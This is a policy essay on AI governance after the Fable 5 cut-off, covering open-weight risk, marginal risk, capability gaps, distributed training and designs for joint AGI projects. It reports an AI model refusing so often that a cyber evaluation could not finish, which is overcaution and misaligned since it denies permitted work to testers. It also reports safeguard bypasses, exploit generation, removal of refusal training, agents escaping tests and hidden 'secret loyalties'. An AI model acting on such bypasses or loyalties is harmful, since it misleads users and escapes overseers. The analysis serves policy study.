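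Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken seriously the possibility of such a cut-off, and that businesses had no ready alternative. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European computing power and frontier research. An article from VUB, a university in Brussels, replied that Europe could not build a model that competed with the best. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reported that many European companies resisted pressure to buy local.

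A company running open weights on its own servers would have kept working, but with a less capable model than Fable 5. Customers could also have switched to Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not affect. Open weights therefore mattered less for getting through those 18 days than for protecting against a longer or wider ban.

CFG warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models may exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency would be weaker, because nobody in China can switch off a copy running in Europe, but users would still rely on Chinese companies for new versions. They would also still depend on the suppliers of chips and data centres. The EU has about 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has about 75%.

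### Why publication is hard to undo

The first argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. The developer usually cannot see how people use downloaded copies, and users can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Image generators provide the clearest evidence of harm from open-weight models. People who produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material most commonly use modified versions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

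Safeguards are also weak in some leading language models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it was set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair their models for every user, but fixes to an open model reach only those who install them.

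Some control over open models remains. Kapoor and colleagues note that many people rent servers from hosting companies, which know which models their customers run and could help to monitor misuse. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This excludes most amateurs, but not hostile states or major criminal groups.

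### Marginal risk

Even when someone uses an open model to cause harm, publication may have added little if the person could have done the same with another tool. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. In simplified form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

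Suppose criminals already carry out 1,000 successful email frauds a month, and a new open model raises the number to 1,050. The model's marginal harm is 50 frauds a month, even if the criminals use it for all 1,050. The framework, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, has six steps:

1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
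3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The Fable 5 dispute shows why the baseline matters. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the marginal risk of this bypass was close to zero, and the suspension did little to keep this capability from attackers.

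Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers release many models in succession. If each of ten releases raises the number of frauds by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but 1,000 frauds become about 1,629. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged that the company's open model gpt-oss added little risk, but warned that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single release causing a clear jump. A regulator therefore needs to consider the total risk as well as the latest addition.

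In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. The evidence has improved since then, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. In November Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases the danger of losing control of AI. Some of them have a stake in the question because they work for Z.ai, which sells access to its models and publishes their weights.

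The most worrying recent evidence is about cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The model's marginal risk depends on whether an attacker could have got similar help elsewhere for a similar price. A closed model with the same ability might refuse, or its provider might notice the attempt. The marginal risk in cybersecurity is therefore probably growing, though nobody has measured it well.

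### A gap of a few months

The effect of restricting closed models depends partly on how soon open models catch up. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

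| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models, so by its tests the cyber gap was shrinking. Epoch's measure of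 general capabilities suggested that the gap was widening slightly.

These estimates depend on the choice of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that standard tests use simple software around the models, and some models do better with the tools they were trained to use. Measuring the lag in months can also be misleading, because four months covers a larger difference in ability if progress speeds up.

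If a regulator blocks public access to a dangerous ability in closed models, but an unrestricted open model with the same ability is released four to seven months later, anyone with enough hardware will then be able to use it. Overseeing only closed models therefore delays the spread of an ability but does not prevent it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open ones.

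The delay can still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in cyber ability. With a lag of four to seven months, comparable open models would arrive between August and November, but AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump. In October, Epoch AI still put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

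Oversight of closed models also covers dangers unrelated to publication, such as agents that escape while a company is testing them. Regulators can include open models too, because developers usually train frontier models in large data centres, where inspectors can examine them before anyone publishes the weights. Inspectors would have to be stricter than with a closed model, because a mistake would be permanent. But most of the leading open models now come from China, so an inspectorate without Chinese cooperation would miss most of them.

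### Training one model in many places

Distributed training could make large data centres less necessary. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text at the same time. After each step they exchange their adjustments to the model so that they all continue with the same version, which requires very fast connections.

A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. A data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits a second can transfer that in about three seconds, while a good office connection of one gigabit a second needs about 19 minutes. If training takes 100,000 steps with one transfer after each, the transfers alone would take more than three and a half years over the office connection.

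Engineers get round this by having sites communicate less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If they combine them every 500 steps, the same run needs 200 transfers, which take less than three days in total. Sites can also compress what they send. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, and an open network has to detect participants who send faulty or malicious updates.

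The American start-up Prime Intellect completed one of the best-known distributed training runs of 2025. It made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world, using reinforcement learning, in which software rewards correct answers. This kind of training is easier to distribute because many machines can generate answers separately and send back only the text. Later that year, however, the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in a single cluster.

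Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is among the largest models that independent participants have trained from scratch over the internet. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 140 times as much, but calls that estimate speculative. Covenant-72B's participants also used data-centre chips rather than home computers.

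Large companies are better placed to use distributed training for frontier models because they can connect their own sites with fast private cables. The method worries people who design verification because inspectors look for large sites, and Scher lists it among the research that a treaty might prohibit.

### Resilience or restricted access

If dangerous abilities spread within months, governments can try to lengthen the delay or prepare for its end. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton who worked on the marginal-risk paper, argue for preparation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to build resilience, the ability to prevent harm where it would occur, limit the damage and recover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

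1. Knowledge of how to build capable AI spreads, so attempts to limit who has it will eventually fail.
2. Enforcing such limits concentrates AI in a few organisations, and a failure or abuse at any of them then affects everyone.
3. Defences at the point of attack work whichever model the attacker used.
4. Governments should therefore rely mainly on these defences.

Fraudulent email is an example. A model asked to write a persuasive message often cannot distinguish a salesperson from a thief. An email filter can check the sender and the links, and it works equally well whether the message came from an open model, a closed model or a person.

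Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He distrusts plans that would leave AI in the hands of one company or government. Open models can contribute to such defences. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

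Supporters of restricted access doubt that defenders can keep up. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result also suggests this, since the attacks were ready before the repair reached users. The delay could be worse for biological attacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even in an emergency. If one attack could kill millions of people, recovering well afterwards would not make up for failing to prevent it.

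Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the hospital would remain vulnerable to other attackers even if no one published another model. Browser makers can also deliver repairs faster. But these replies work better for cybersecurity than for pathogens, because people cannot install an update against a pathogen. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and much weaker for one that writes convincing spam.

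Restriction and resilience can also support each other. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable software, and an open model able to exploit that software will appear in six. If the hospital starts now, it will be exposed for three months, rather than the nine it would have faced had the developer published the weights immediately. If it starts only when the model appears, it will still be exposed for nine months. CFG therefore wants both stricter release standards for more dangerous models and spending on public defences. It suggests that vetted researchers could still download models too risky to publish.

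Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. He presented this as a fallback in case legal liability for harm proved too weak. Such a pause could stop large training runs, but defenders would still have to deal with open models small enough to run on a home computer.

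## One joint AI project or several competing ones

Decentralised AI can also mean that several independent laboratories work at the frontier. Some proposals would merge those laboratories into a single project, which is different from overseeing them. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors in many countries but builds no power stations, while the physics laboratory CERN builds accelerators for its member states but does not control other organisations' research. A joint AI project would combine building and oversight only if it also decided who else may train frontier models.

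Most plans for a joint project aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people. No laboratory has agreed to join such a project.

### Three kinds of "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool expertise and money for fundamental research that no single country could afford, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Members pay roughly in line with their national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. An AI laboratory could not safely publish its results in the same way, because nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

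People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three kinds of institution. The most limited kind, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed, would do only safety research and leave companies to compete as they do now.

Another version of the joint project would help Europe catch up commercially. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for Europe to pool its AI resources as it did for physics. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that such a project would cost €30–35 billion over three years. They counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers in 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million.

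CFG's *Building CERN for AI* adds a plan for governing the laboratory. Representatives of the member countries would have final control, and two independent expert boards would review its mission and its decisions to scale up and deploy models. The founders would be EU and neighbouring states, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These countries, the EU and selected companies would pay most of the cost, and the laboratory would earn some income from licences and from renting out its computers.

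The laboratory's budget comes to about €10–12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The laboratory might therefore never reach the frontier. If it did, Europe would depend less on foreign suppliers, but one more developer would be competing to build advanced AI.

The most ambitious version would absorb much of the frontier work that companies do now. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants it to work in this order:

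1. Build chips and data centres that even the most capable states could not break into.
2. Pool safety research and agree on a plan for making models far more capable than people.
3. Build those models.
4. Distribute smaller versions of them around the world.

Security comes first because pooling everyone's best methods in a poorly protected building would mainly benefit whoever stole them. Brundage's definition leaves open who would own the project and how it would make decisions. He also admits that there is no detailed plan yet for companies and governments to judge. Even a very large project would not have a monopoly unless governments also stopped others from training frontier models.

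### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, was both a business and a diplomatic project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Under agreements signed in 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia jointly funded and owned the network. They received satellite service, a return on their money and access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

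Votes depended on expected use, so the United States began with 60.1%. On important decisions it needed another 12.5% of the vote, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the additional share it needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. The network covered the globe by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

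Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this design. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to chip supply. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

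The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. That threshold is 1,000 times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, so most developers would not need permission. The project would both build models and authorise other developers' models, which puts it on the top two rungs of the ladder.

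With 52% of the shares, the United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as changing the model's basic instructions or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. It would still need the founders' agreement, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that condition out.

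MacAskill thinks the United States might accept a joint project because its allies would share the cost, secure its supply of chips and help it recruit people who would not work for a purely American project. The allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Countries negotiated Intelsat in only two years after Congress acted, but its satellites had much less military importance than AGI would.

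### Companies with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, proposes leaving development to companies that investors worldwide can own. Individuals, pension funds and governments could buy shares, including those from rival powers such as China, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. The host government would still regulate the companies. Bostrom argues that established property law may be more reliable than a scheme designed for AGI, and that a company would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose any attempt to seize the company.

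His model could have one AGI company or several, and he does not choose between them. With one company, governments might subsidise it, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. With several, the result would look much like today's industry, but with wider ownership and firmer promises to investors.

Bostrom compares ownership through investment with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. The government project scores 0.96 if every American has an equal stake, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership through investment would therefore be slightly more equal, though billions of people own no shares.

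Control could be much more concentrated than profit. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and a special class carries 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares in that special class and the public held the other 99% as ordinary shares, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the basic model doesn't guarantee this.

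Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government. The United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, and owning part of the company would not have restored their access. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and public pledges to make such interference harder.

| Design | Who owns and pays for it | Who decides | What happens to rivals |
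|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | Governments and donors | Its members and researchers | They carry on |
| European catch-up laboratory | The EU, member countries and some companies | Member countries | They carry on |
| Brundage's coalition | Companies and countries | Not settled | They join or fall far behind |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member countries and investors | The United States, with a check by allies on major decisions | They need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |
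| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | They carry on, or one company absorbs them |

### What a single project might gain and lose

The main argument for a single project is that it could be more careful. Companies that fear losing a race have a reason to skip tests, as in the racing game. A project with a long lead could pause when a model showed alarming abilities and give its safety team months to work. Brundage adds that the best security engineer in the world can currently help only one developer, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. A merger would put the best people on the same problem.

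But a merger would also remove the competitors best placed to catch the project's mistakes. They have the expertise to find faults in a rival's model and a commercial reason to publicise them. A single project would have one management team and one security system, so a bad decision or a successful theft would affect the world's most capable model. Customers would have no other supplier if the project raised its prices or withheld its best systems.

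A joint project could also endanger free expression. Inspectors can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without deciding how it should discuss abortion or a disputed massacre. The board of a joint project could not avoid such questions, because somebody has to write the model's instructions. If there were no other frontier model, one set of values would shape the answers everyone received, and users could not compare them with a competitor's. The project could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt its model, but it could later withdraw that permission.

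### Why Forethought leans against a merger

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is one of the few detailed attempts to weigh the effects of centralising Western AGI development, either by merging all the projects or by shutting down all but the leader. They expect that centralising would reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power, but are unsure how large either effect would be.

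It is unclear whether merging Western AI projects into one would slow the race with China. A merged project could use all the West's computing power and build a bigger lead, which would give it time to pause. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, try to slow the American project, or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to order a pause at the critical moment.

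It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. A very large project might employ so many people in so many buildings that it became harder to protect than several small ones. Instead of creating a single project, the US government could impose strict security on every company.

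Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They expect regulation to control much of the racing between Western companies, and think competition sometimes makes companies safer, since each can publish safety research or expose a rival's failings. They have not seen a plan for checks and balances that an enormously powerful project could not ignore. They also reject the claim that rising costs make a merger inevitable. If building AGI cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two projects could each earn $125 billion and still make a profit.

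They list several ways they could be wrong. Good regulation might prove impossible, China might be unable to speed up, or only a single project might be secure enough. They also think the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. One design they like would limit a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and require it to share its models with competing companies that would adapt and sell them.

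Readers who commented on the analysis raised several objections:

- Each extra project is another chance for somebody to build an AI that escapes human control.
- Thieves need to break into only the weakest of several laboratories, and more laboratories means more people who can leak secrets.
- A merged project might reach dangerous abilities sooner, so it is misleading to compare one project with several on the same date. A fairer comparison would look at how each handles a model of the same ability.
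- Concentrated power in human hands matters only if humans still control the AI.

The last objection is the most important, because Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers in the field do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. But that person would still need evidence that a merger makes such a catastrophe less likely, and the possible Chinese response leaves that in doubt. Other readers opposed a merger because the government might put someone in charge who did not take the dangers seriously.

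### When a governing board splits

In a hypothetical case, the nine-member consortium controls the only superhuman AI system. The United States and four allies want the system to help their intelligence services identify foreign activists. The system's basic instructions forbid this, and the other four founders refuse to change them.

Only five of the nine founders support the proposal, so it fails under the rules, which require six. But the draft treaty mentions only the share of votes, so the United States might be able to pass the proposal alone under that text.

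The engineers who train and run the model are the ones who could change it. Retraining a large model takes time and computing power, so other staff would probably notice. But developers also steer models with written instructions that the software adds to each request, and an engineer with the right access could change those in minutes. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. This protects a stored copy, but a model in use has to run on chips, and Brundage wrote that the protected areas of current chips were too small for a frontier model. Whoever controlled the building that housed the chips might therefore be able to copy a running model.

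The four dissenting governments would notice only if their own inspectors could see the model's instructions and records of what it did. Ordinary users would see nothing unusual, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to compare it with. Hadshar and Davidson worry particularly about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to favour the developers or a small group. A model with such a loyalty could give good advice on most subjects and slant its advice only when the group's interests were at stake.

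If the dissenters did find out, they might try to switch the system off. MacAskill wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can use. If any one leader could act alone, a single government could shut down a system that hospitals everywhere relied on. Bostrom suggests giving several countries a key each and stopping the data centres only when enough of those countries, perhaps two-thirds, withdraw their consent. With nine founders, that would take six, so the four dissenters could block an official change but could not shut the system down to stop a secret one.

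The United States' partners in a joint project could cut the power to data centres on their own territory, but half of the computing would be in the United States. If the Americans had already copied the model, they could carry on without their partners. The voting rules would protect dissenting countries only if those countries could see what was running and had the physical means to stop it.

If instead three American companies had systems of similar ability and the head of one ordered the same change, it would be easier to make because no foreign government would have a vote. But it would also be easier to discover, since the other two companies could test the product, hire the first company's former employees and win customers by exposing the change. Even if they failed to stop it, their systems could help people detect the surveillance and defend themselves. This makes it less likely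 that one small group could use superhuman AI unchallenged.

That protection has limits. Competitors can test only what a company sells, and a company could keep its most capable model for itself. If one company were far ahead, the others' systems might be too weak to help. If the order came from the US government, all three companies would face the same pressure, and the foreign founders of a consortium might be a better check than two American competitors.

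The risk of an accident rises with three companies. If each independently had a 5% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

If racing raised each of the three companies' risk to 8%, their combined risk would be about 22%. These figures are invented, and the risks would not be fully independent, since companies copy one another's methods and could make the same mistake. A single project might also become careless without competitors to expose it, but its risk would have to rise from 5% to more than 14% to exceed the combined risk of three companies at 5% each. Open weights would be another check on power, but would also give people whom nobody could supervise access to the system.

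### If the project became a world government

A single project might gain more than a commercial monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how its board could end up governing the world without anyone having planned it:

1. The first project to build AGI decides what instructions the system follows.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has a superintelligence and nobody else does.
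3. The superintelligence can automate most of the economy, build an army or disarm other countries.
4. Whoever controls the project then decides what happens to everyone else.

Forethought presents this as one possibility among several. The second step is the easiest to doubt. Open models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, so a leader would have to gain decisive power very quickly or pull much further ahead. A private company is less likely than a government to reach the fourth step, because its government could take over the company first.

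To prepare for this outcome, Forethought would have a coalition of democracies run the project, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A project open to every country would be fairer, but Forethought doubts that the United States would join and fears that authoritarian governments would gain influence. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

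Forethought also argues that most of the gain in representation comes from avoiding a dictator. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. But that second step adds 7.9 billion people, who may not accept that including them is the smaller gain.

Each country's share of the votes would depend on its size or contribution and would then stay fixed. Otherwise a country could gain power by raising its population, perhaps by creating digital people who counted as citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could become unfair as populations changed.

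The arrangement would also expire. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A dominant country can accept less power later, as the United States did when it agreed to the 40% cap in Intelsat. But the Americans had expected their technical lead in satellites to shrink. The leader of a successful AGI project might expect its lead to grow, and would then have little reason to give up control when the deadline came.

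Countries outside the coalition would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought considers these assurances important because a country that feared permanent domination might steal the weights, cut corners to catch up or attack the data centres.

Excluded powers have good reasons not to trust such promises. The more powerful the project became, the less they could do if it broke them. The members would also decide which outsiders had followed the rules and deserved the benefits. China could join under MacAskill's plan, but not as a founder, and the United States would still hold most of the votes. Instead of joining Intelsat on American terms, the Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did little harm, but a rushed rival to an AGI project could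 cause the disaster that the merger was meant to prevent.

Giving outsiders shares and some of the keys to the data centres would make the promises more credible, because outsiders could then respond to a breach. Bostrom thinks investment might make rivals slightly less eager to race but would not currently persuade them to abandon their own projects. Giving China real power over the system would also make the plan much less attractive to Washington.

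Another proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would bring in outsiders earlier, so that they could bargain before a single project had won. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on what should follow. But a month is very little time to reach such an agreement, since even the small group that founded Intelsat needed two years. An American pause also would not by itself stop work in China.

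## Designs meant to combine oversight with free expression and open development

A body that only oversees AI leaves competing laboratories in place, but its rules could restrict what their models say or make training too expensive for small groups. Researchers and campaigners have suggested several limits on such a body, and some would avoid creating a single regulator.

### A closed list of dangerous abilities

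The most direct way to limit an international AI body is through a founding treaty that lists the AI abilities it may regulate. The list might include carrying out a cyberattack unaided, giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and escaping the developer's control. The treaty would also forbid the body from setting, recommending or testing for any content rule, so its officials would have no authority to score chatbots for "information integrity", for example.

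Requiring national parliaments to approve amendments protects free expression but slows oversight. If a model developed a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen, the body would have to wait while parliaments considered an amendment. Members could allow provisional additions that lapsed after a year unless parliaments ratified them, but a government that wanted a content rule could use the same procedure.

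Loose wording could also defeat the list's purpose. If the list named "manipulating the public" as a capability, testers could measure it only by judging what a model tells people. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, count AI-enabled propaganda among the harms that cross borders. They want an AI organisation's founders to agree early on which risks it would cover, and its board to prevent members from using it for political ends outside its mandate. But if propaganda were on the list, a rule about political speech could fall within that mandate.

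Critics may not be satisfied even when a treaty expressly excludes content. In 2012 members of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) revised a treaty in Dubai. They expressly excluded the content of communications from its scope, but included an article calling for governments to act against spam. The United States and Britain were among those who feared that governments would cite such provisions to justify controlling the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty and 55 did not.

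### How two technical mandates developed

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the system of internet domain names, such as those ending in .org or .fr. It has largely kept to this narrow task. When the US government stopped supervising ICANN in 2016, some American politicians feared that foreign governments would use the organisation to censor websites. ICANN's revised bylaws forbid it to regulate the content of services that use domain names. People harmed by a decision that goes beyond its mission can take the case to independent reviewers. Governments advise ICANN through a committee but do not control its board. The committee had representatives from 179 countries, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024).

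After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's national domains, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral. An organisation that refuses a request with so much public sympathy can more easily refuse a repressive one.

The limit has gaps. ICANN's older contracts require domain sellers to ban their customers from piracy and fraud, and the bylaws protect those contracts from challenge. Governments can still block websites themselves. An AI inspectorate would find it harder to stay neutral, because its testers would have to read a model's answers, whereas ICANN can manage domain names without reading the websites.

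The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and its mandate later grew to cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. In 2001 it added Recommendation 8, which is meant to stop terrorists from abusing non-profit organisations. ICNL, a group that works on non-profit law, notes that access to some international financial markets depends on compliance with FATF's standards. Governments therefore have a strong reason to adopt them.

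Some governments went much further than they needed to. *FATF's Recommendation 8*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes onerous licensing rules and intrusive audit powers imposed on non-profits, although several assessments had found that terrorists seldom abused such organisations. RUSI's *Suppression Laundering* examined 126 targets of deliberate misuse in 34 countries between 2013 and 2023. Governments froze critics' bank accounts on suspicion alone, searched financial records for damaging information, and held opponents in long pre-trial detention on weak charges. In July 2022 one Southeast Asian government executed an opposition figure on charges that included terrorist financing.

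Half of these cases involved no non-profit. Governments used FATF's general standards, on matters such as asset freezes, against people such as journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians. Mandate creep therefore explains only part of the problem. FATF had no rule about speech, and governments could have frozen a critic's account in FATF's name even if it had never looked beyond money laundering. RUSI collected known cases, so its study does not show how common the misuse is, and some of these governments would probably have found another law to use. But a government could misuse an AI safety standard in the same way, for instance by suspending an opposition newspaper's chatbot over an invented security fault.

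FATF was slow to respond to such effects and began a major review of them only in 2021. In November 2023, 22 years after it adopted Recommendation 8, it amended the text and acknowledged that misapplication had led countries to take disproportionate measures, according to FATF's *Non-profit organisations*. An article in Just Security welcomed the change but argued that it would not stop governments that deliberately misuse the standard.

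### Exempting small developers

Thresholds protect open development by exempting small projects. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, that governments require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the licensing plan, the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B with about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP would not have needed a licence for the model.

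The exemption would shrink if regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with technical progress. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a threshold that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, which would bring a project the size of Covenant-72B under oversight, and to 3.7 × 10²² after three. If regulators left the threshold at 10²⁴, increasingly capable models would escape oversight. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate how fast methods are improving from models' test results and training compute, without learning the developers' secrets.

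A developer might also divide a training run among several data centres to stay below the limit. Trager and colleagues propose requiring the centres to report customers who train frontier models, so that regulators could add up the computing used at each. But an exemption for small training runs also covers someone who downloads a large open model and removes its safeguards with a little further training. Regulators cannot use a computing threshold to distinguish that person from a hospital that adapts the same model to read scans.

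### Monitoring chips without reading conversations

Inspectors could check what models developers train without seeing what users ask. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023, cited by Trager and colleagues, in which advanced chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched. They would also need to track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors did not know about.

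This protects users' privacy and makes it harder for a safety body to start policing conversations. But inspectors would miss harm that occurs when a model is in use. If an agent broke into another company's server, inspectors might learn from the chips only that a model was running. Training is also becoming harder to separate from use, because in reinforcement learning a model generates large numbers of answers during training.

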